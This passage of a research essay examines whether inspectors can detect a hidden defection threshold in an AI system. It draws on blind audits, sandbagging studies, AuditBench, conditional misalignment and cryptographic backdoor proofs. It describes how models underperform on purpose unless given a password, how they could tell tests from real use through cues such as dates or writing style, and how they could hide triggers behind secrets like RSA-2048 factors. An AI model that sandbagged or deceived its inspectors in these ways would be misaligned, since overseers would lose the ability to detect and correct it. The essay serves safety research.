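The method gives evidence about whether a model has a hidden behaviour and suggests what the trigger is about. If reports of defecting peers ranked near the top, operators would have a reason to test the model with different shares of its peers defecting. But a high rank might only mean that the situation is unfamiliar to the model, a problem shared by alarms that detect rarely used routes through a model.

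### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such an exercise in 2025, and three of four human teams discovered that the model had a hidden objective related to exploiting its reward.

Auditors did much worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), where they had to judge whether each of five models had a hidden condition at all. Two of the models, based on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, deliberately underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits intended to mislead the auditors. After 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They had missed one underperformer and accused all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission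 to train the models, they got two right.

Removing the behaviour was easier than detecting it. Further training on one correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both underperformers. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. Training on other tests, where the models had not been underperforming, did not restore their performance. To remove a defection threshold this way, operators might therefore need convincing examples of the situation beyond τ, since further training on everyday cooperation could leave the threshold unchanged.

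Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced human auditors with an AI agent so they could repeat the audit many times. They trained 56 versions of the same Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. At first, many of the models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They told the auditing agent, which was based on Claude Haiku 4.5, that it had to find a planted behaviour. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

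| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many samples of the model writing the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words the agent's tool supplied | 51.6% |
| A change to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model, which had been trained on documents describing its behaviour, and 22.2% of the time on the hardest, which had been trained on example conversations and more strongly trained not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues add that all their models may be easier to audit than ones whose bad behaviour emerges more diffusely. On the other hand,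 Haiku is the smallest line of Claude models, and a stronger agent might do better.

In one behaviour, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this in ordinary chat. When it had the model write users' messages, many of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the condition in 29 of 32 attempts on two of the four versions. Like Microsoft's scanner, this tool benefits from the model's tendency to reproduce the situations it was trained on. A threshold beyond anything in the training data might leave no such clue.

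In another behaviour, the model gradually became much more peppy as a conversation went on. Summaries of long conversations explicitly described the rising enthusiasm, but the agent missed the behaviour because it mistook the enthusiasm for flattery and didn't connect it to the length of the conversation. An auditor looking for a defection threshold could make the same mistake by noticing that a system sometimes contributes less without relating this to how many of its peers have defected.

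### Conditions that nobody chose

In all the successful cases so far, someone had chosen the trigger. *Conditional misalignment* describes triggers that fine-tuning produced without anyone choosing them. Betley and colleagues had deliberately trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It gave such answers 20% of the time on ordinary prompts and 65% when the prompts resembled a coding task, though no one had told it to behave worse in that context.

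This condition changes how often the model misbehaves, whereas the planted triggers were meant to turn misbehavior on or off. One test in each context could easily miss the difference in rates, but twenty in each would usually reveal it. If a learned defection threshold worked the same way, operators would have to estimate how often the model defects at each share of defecting peers, and there might be no exact τ to find.

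The conditions can also be hard to guess. *Conditional misalignment* reports another experiment, on models with a hidden Hitler persona. Their training had included an instruction meant to keep the persona from appearing elsewhere. Repeating that instruction brought the persona back. So did the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", and some seemingly unrelated prompts that shared only a few words with the original. Repeatedly halving the range to find a threshold works only if the system cooperates on one side of it and defects on the other. An inspector can't assume this when an instruction and its opposite have the same effect.

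## Whether a learned defection threshold meets the conditions of the proofs

Snoogle's backdoors stay hidden because four conditions hold: someone wants to hide them, a random secret controls them, there is a known kind of honest model for comparison, and exposing them requires solving a hard problem. Ordinary training may meet only some of these conditions. If any is missing, the proof doesn't apply to a defection threshold that nobody planted, though the threshold could still be hard to read for another reason.

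Reading a threshold can mean establishing that a system has one, finding its level, or staging a situation in which the system crosses it. Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the others. With the signature backdoor, for example, an inspector can know the whole condition and still be unable to stage it. If a system stops cooperating in a single test, the inspector knows that the threshold is at or below the tested level, but not exactly where.

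### Whether anyone is hiding it

In the proofs, Snoogle knows the inspector's method and designs the model to defeat it. Gradient descent only adjusts weights to reduce error on training examples, and nothing in that procedure favours a threshold that is hard to find.

ARC nonetheless treats training as an adversary, since it can assume little about what training produces. It acknowledges that an adversary without constraints always wins, and that any particular constraint may be unrealistic. In the game by Christiano and colleagues, the trigger is chosen at random, whereas a system that reasons about when to defect would choose its own. ARC suggests that it might be closer to real training to require the attacker to learn the original model from a dataset, work within a limited computing budget, or leave a record of its computation for the defender. These are proposals for further work,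 without theorems so far.

Training can come to favour hidden thresholds if developers act on what inspectors find. Suppose 100 of 1,000 trained models have a threshold, and an inspector catches 90 of them. If the developers discard those 90, 10 of the remaining 910 models have a threshold, or 1.1% instead of 10%. But this inspector can't read any of those 10 thresholds, so repeating the inspection doesn't help.

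*some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* describes a similar pressure within a single training run. If developers penalise the bad behaviour that testers find, the system may learn to confine it to situations the testers don't cover. According to the post, this makes testing hopeless if testers don't look inside the model. But this pressure is much weaker than Snoogle's design, because it makes a threshold hard to find for the inspectors whose findings shaped the training, whereas the proofs cover every efficient inspector, including those using methods not yet invented.

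### A secret without a keyholder

Snoogle draws its key at random and keeps it. Training also uses many random numbers, to set the starting weights and the order of the examples. The developers can record these numbers, but a buyer who receives only the finished weights doesn't have that record. The comparison with the proofs also requires the randomness to end up in the condition for defecting, and ordinary training has no step that puts it there.

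Adding a random secret to that condition would hide the threshold from inspectors, but it would also keep events from triggering it. Snoogle's trigger is useful because Snoogle can produce it on demand. If a system defected only when a tenth of its peers had done so and its input contained a random 128-bit string that nobody knew, it would almost certainly never defect. To affect the system's behavior, a threshold has to respond to evidence the system will encounter, such as news reports or messages from other systems.

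This evidence can be worded in countless ways, but the condition behind it may have few possible values. A share of defectors, rounded to the nearest percentage point, has 101 possible values. Twenty yes/no facts have about a million combinations, and an inspector running one test a second could try them all in about 12 days.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a learned condition that may have been even simpler. Researchers put loopholes into a training environment to tempt models into deceptive behaviour. The models learned to behave safely in tests and unsafely elsewhere, relying on superficial cues such as writing style. An auditor may write formally, while an ordinary user writes casually and makes typos. An inspector who suspected this could send the same request in both styles. The researchers set out to provoke such behaviour,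 so their result doesn't show how often it arises otherwise.

### Ten tests or 2¹²⁸

Suppose a system's behaviour changes once, at a single level of perceived support, meaning the share of its peers that it believes would defect with it. It cooperates below τ and defects from τ upwards. The inspector can stage any level convincingly. A test at full support shows whether there is a threshold at all. If there is one and τ = 0.3, the search for it begins like this:

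1. At a support of 0.5, the system defects, so τ is at most 0.5.
2. At 0.25, it cooperates, so τ is above 0.25.
3. At 0.375, it defects, so τ is between 0.25 and 0.375.

Each test halves the remaining range. Ten tests locate τ to within 1/1024 of the original range.

Now suppose the system defects only if the input also contains a 128-bit secret. The inspector doesn't have the secret, so the system cooperates in all ten tests, including the one at full support, whatever the value of τ. An inspector who didn't know about the secret would wrongly conclude that there was no threshold. If the inspector added a random guess at the secret to each test, the chance that any of the ten guesses was right would be about 3 × 10⁻³⁸.

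The halving works because levels of support have an order. When the system cooperates at 0.25, the inspector can rule out every threshold up to 0.25, but a wrong guess at the secret rules out only that guess. If the system revealed how many bits of each guess were right, the inspector could flip one bit at a time and find the secret in at most 129 tests. Cryptographers design their schemes to give no such partial feedback. If a defection condition arose in ordinary training, it would be free of partial feedback only by accident.

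### Defecting on the factors of RSA-2048

A condition that testers can't stage can still come true later if someone finds the secret it depends on. The earlier example of a model that behaves badly only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 illustrates this. A comment on *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* traces the example to Christiano and quotes his version, which he called "simple but silly". *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post about research done at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, also credits him with the idea. Training doesn't need to generate a key in this example, because RSA-2048 is public and its factors exist whether or not anyone knows them.

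*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* extends the example to any condition that is easier to check than to produce. The date is a more ordinary example. If the training data include a lot of web text, a later date is good evidence that training is over. Testers can easily put a false date in a prompt, but it is harder to forge a convincing year of news.

The system might even use a condition that nobody has proved possible. Another comment on *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* gives the example of an input whose SHA-512 hash, a 512-bit fingerprint, is all zeros. Such an input very probably exists, but an adversary who reported this condition to the trainers couldn't show that the bad behaviour would ever occur.

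Conditions like these are the best argument that testing could fail completely. They also don't require gradient descent to discover any cryptography, because a system that understood its situation could adopt such a condition by reasoning. A language model that has read how RSA works can check the factors with a calculator.

But waiting for the factors is a poor way for a system to defect successfully, because they might appear decades too late or when none of its peers would join in. A useful condition has to depend on whether defection could succeed, and the system usually has to judge that from ordinary evidence, which testers can imitate. The main exception is evidence whose authenticity the system can verify, such as the signed messages from peers discussed earlier.

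Once the factors become public, operators can also use them in their own checks, as *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* points out. If they show all news to a test copy before the working system sees it, they will catch a system that misbehaves as soon as it reads the factors. The post warns that this may not be enough, because a system could disable the check before the factors arrive.

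Operators who can read a condition don't have to stage it, as with the signature backdoor. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* bases a training method on this. The adversary only has to describe a situation, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer with tools for looking inside the model then estimates how likely the model is to misbehave in that situation, and training penalises the model accordingly. The post concludes that the method has little chance of working without tools that make the model transparent enough.

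Reading might also fail if the system's check is obfuscated. A comment on *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* notes that it generally takes a lot of computation to tell whether two circuits compute the same function. Making the system behave as if it had seen the factors could then require arbitrarily large changes to its internals. Even where editing works, it can raise false alarms. Another comment gives the example of a harmless system with a circuit that predicts what a hostile opponent would do. A careless edit might make the system take those hostile actions itself.

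### When the system doubts the test

The ten-test search assumed that the system believes every staged report. Suppose instead that the system gives each report a probability *c* of being genuine, and assumes that none of its peers would defect if the report is fake. If it is then told that a share *s* of its peers would join it, its perceived support is *cs*.

With *c* = 0.5 and τ = 0.3, the system defects in tests once the reported share reaches 0.6. Ten tests would locate this value precisely, but it is twice the real threshold. Operators who relied on it would think they were safe at a real share of 0.4, where the system would already defect if it believed what it saw. If τ were 0.6, the system would cooperate in every test.

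Halving fails altogether if the system finds extreme reports less credible. It might assign a probability of 0.8 to a report of 50% being true, but only 0.2 to a report of 90%. The perceived support would then be 0.4 and 0.18, so with τ = 0.3 the system would defect at 50% and cooperate at 90%.

A more cautious system might refuse to defect unless it was nearly certain that the situation was real. No test would then trigger defection, as with the 128-bit secret. But testers can gradually make a fake situation more convincing, for instance by copying the format of real reports, whereas they can't get gradually closer to a cryptographic secret. If a probe like the one for the sleeper agents worked on such a system, it could also show whether a change had brought the system closer to defecting.

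*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* also works out what tests are worth when a system can't tell them from real use. In its simplest model, the system has a fixed but unknown probability of defecting at each step. If the inspector starts out treating all values of this probability as equally likely and then sees *n* steps of cooperation, the chance of at least one defection in the next *m* steps is

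*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

After a million clean tests, the chance of a defection in the next 10,000 decisions is about 1%.

Deliberate random defection gives almost the same result. Suppose the system defects at the rate that maximises its chance of passing every test and then defecting at least once in real use. It passes the tests about 37% of the time. If it passes, its chance of defecting at least once in the next 10,000 decisions is *m*/(*n* + *m*), again about 1%.

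According to the post, this guarantee no longer holds if the system can find any difference between tests and real use. The guarantee also does not cover a threshold that the tests never approached.

### Thresholds that depend on many things

A system might weigh the share of defectors against many other things, such as its operators' ability to regain control. This doesn't necessarily make the threshold much harder to find. Suppose the system defects once a weighted sum of 20 quantities passes a limit. The inspector starts from a situation in which all 20 are zero and the system cooperates, then gradually raises some of them until the system defects. With ten tests along one such path, the inspector can locate a point on the boundary between cooperation and defection quite accurately. Twenty suitably chosen paths give 20 points, enough to estimate all the weights relative to the limit, for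 a total of about 200 tests.

The search takes far more tests if the threshold for support can differ for every combination of circumstances. With 20 yes/no circumstances, there are about a million thresholds, and finding them all takes about ten million tests. With 100, it takes about 10³¹ tests, which is too many to run.

A network with a trillion weights can't store 10³⁰ unrelated thresholds. Some shorter rule would have to generate them, and training would have to find that rule. How hard the thresholds are for an inspector to read therefore depends partly on which rules training can find.

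### What gradient descent can find

No efficient algorithm can learn a pseudorandom function from examples of its outputs. An algorithm that did could predict new outputs better than chance and so distinguish them from random bits, which the definition of a pseudorandom function rules out. Gradient descent with a feasible number of steps is an efficient algorithm. Training therefore can't produce the pseudorandom function that Christiano and colleagues' impossibility result relies on just by fitting examples of it.

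Gradient descent also fails on some far simpler functions, such as parities, the products of selected inputs that came up in the cleaning of decision trees. With *n* inputs of +1 or −1, there are 2ⁿ parities. Suppose a network is learning one parity, χ, from random inputs. With the usual squared-error loss, the gradient for a given weight depends on χ only through the average of χ(*x*)*g*(*x*), where *g* measures how the network's output changes when that weight changes.

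Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, which makes them perpendicular in the geometric sense. It follows that the squares of these averages, added up over all 2ⁿ parities, equal the average of *g*². If the average of *g*² is 1, the typical size of the signal for one parity is

√(1/2ⁿ) = 2^(−*n*/2).

For *n* = 100, this is about 10⁻¹⁵. The random error in a gradient estimated from a million examples is about 10⁻³, a trillion times larger. The gradient therefore looks practically the same whichever parity the network is supposed to learn.

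The result doesn't cover parities that involve only a few numbers. There are only 161,700 parities of three numbers out of 100, so the same calculation allows a typical signal of up to about 0.0025, which a million examples could reveal.

However, an inspector who controls the inputs could easily find a full parity by testing one input, then changing one number at a time to see whether the output flips. For 100 numbers, this takes 101 tests. If a defection condition had this form and the inspector could set up each circumstance separately, the condition would be harder to find through training than through inspection. Hiding it from the inspector as well would take more than a rule that mixes many facts together.

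Bogdanov and colleagues give a broader reason to doubt that training would produce strong cryptography by accident. They argue that constructions without rigid mathematical structure are almost always insecure, and mention that modern attackers can easily solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. They also note that neural networks have not broken any standardised cryptographic scheme. Their own result is the obvious counterexample, but its hardness comes from a layer that training does not change.

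These limits apply to what a network learns by fitting examples. Training data on everyday cooperation contains no examples of what to do beyond τ, so a threshold would come from how the system generalizes. A system that can follow a written procedure may also use functions that gradient descent could never have learned from examples of their outputs. The learning results make it unlikely that a system would acquire a cryptographic lock by accident, but they don't rule out the system choosing to use one.

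### Clean models and typical networks

The proofs compare backdoored models with honestly trained ones, but a threshold that nobody planted comes from honest training itself. If a tenth of training runs produced a system with a threshold, the clean models to compare against would be the other nine tenths, and nobody could collect examples of those without already being able to tell which systems had thresholds.

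One can still define undetectability as the difficulty of telling these two groups apart. An inspector with unlimited time could always do so, because of the limit on statistical hiding. Any claim that the threshold can't be read from the weights must therefore rest on a computational problem that is hard to solve for the networks that training actually produces.

No one has identified such a problem. ARC concludes that static detection of deceptive alignment is infeasible "under worst-case assumptions", which means that no efficient method works for every possible model. Some method might still work for nearly all models that arise in practice. Similarly, most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can decide, for every circuit, whether any input makes it output 1, yet engineers routinely solve large cases of this problem when they check chip designs.

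The theorem about circuits by Christiano and colleagues has the same limitation. It shows that an attacker who can choose any circuit can defeat all efficient defenders, but it doesn't establish how many circuits allow this. Christiano and colleagues also found a very fast defence for decision trees with random inputs. Defending trained networks could resemble either case.

The lattice results are stronger because they show that random instances are as hard as the worst ones, but they apply to matrices of independent Gaussian numbers. Extending them to a learned threshold would require a proof that anyone who could read thresholds from trained weights could also solve a lattice problem. That proof would need a description of how trained weights vary, which is missing.

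### Obfuscation that nobody intended

ARC accepts that ordinary training is unlikely to produce the exact construction in the impossibility result. It thinks a trained network could much more plausibly be "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense, meaning that it behaves differently in a few situations and its internals are too tangled for anyone to see this. ARC therefore argues that the theoretical possibility of obfuscation should be treated as a potential practical problem.

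According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an inspector might examine every part of a model and still miss a disposition, because deceptive alignment would lie in how the parts interact. One part might estimate how many peers have defected, another whether operators could regain control, and a third might compare the likely results of different plans. Each would be useful in a system that always cooperates, but together they could produce a defection threshold. ARC therefore wants to divide a model into pieces that are independent of each other as well as simple. Individual neurons don't qualify, because their behaviour is correlated.

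The strongest argument for unreadability that doesn't involve cryptography is that the model may not have a finished threshold yet. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers a system that is honest now but would become deceptive if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. An inspector who searched its weights for a plan to defect would find none. To predict the threshold, the inspector would have to work out what the system would conclude in circumstances it hasn't met, and there may be no quicker way than to let the system reason.

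Those who expect thresholds to be readable can answer that informal obfuscation comes with no guarantee. Cryptographic obfuscation defeats all efficient methods if its assumptions hold, but people may be able to read a tangled network with better tools or more patience. Jane Street's *can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes how a solver eventually worked out what a network did, after the trading firm published it as a puzzle without explaining it. This example shows only that people can sometimes read an unfamiliar network, because the firm meant its puzzle to be solved and a large language model is a much harder case.

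### What the training record is worth

Developers have information about how their model was trained, which the inspector in the proofs lacks. ARC suggests that this information might make runtime detection feasible even for an obfuscated model, and compares it to the attacker's secret key in the construction by Christiano and colleagues.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* proposes one way to use the record. Developers save versions of the system during training, search them for the point at which bad behaviour first appeared, and retrain from just before it. If the behaviour persists once it has appeared, a binary search of 1,000 versions takes only ten checks. For a model with 70 billion weights stored in two bytes each, all 1,000 versions would take up 140 terabytes, which a large developer could afford to store.

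The search needs some way to recognise the disposition in each version. If the finished system cooperates in every staged test because it recognises them as tests, testing it again won't help. An early version might not yet recognise them. Suppose version 400 defects in a test where 30% of its peers have defected, while version 700 cooperates in the same test. Training may have removed the threshold, or the system may have learned to recognise the test. Developers with only the finished system would not know that its behaviour had changed.

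The post relies on a similar gap when it proposes that a trusted earlier version help oversee each later one. This works only if the system can't learn to deceive its overseer between inspections.

A training record is much harder to use than a cryptographic key, however. The key lets a defender compute the right answer for any input and compare it with the system's output. The record contains a huge number of small changes to the weights, and nobody knows how to calculate from them what the system would do after a tenth of its peers had defected. If the disposition to defect appeared only when the system became able to reason about its situation, there might also be no version that had the threshold but couldn't yet recognise a test.
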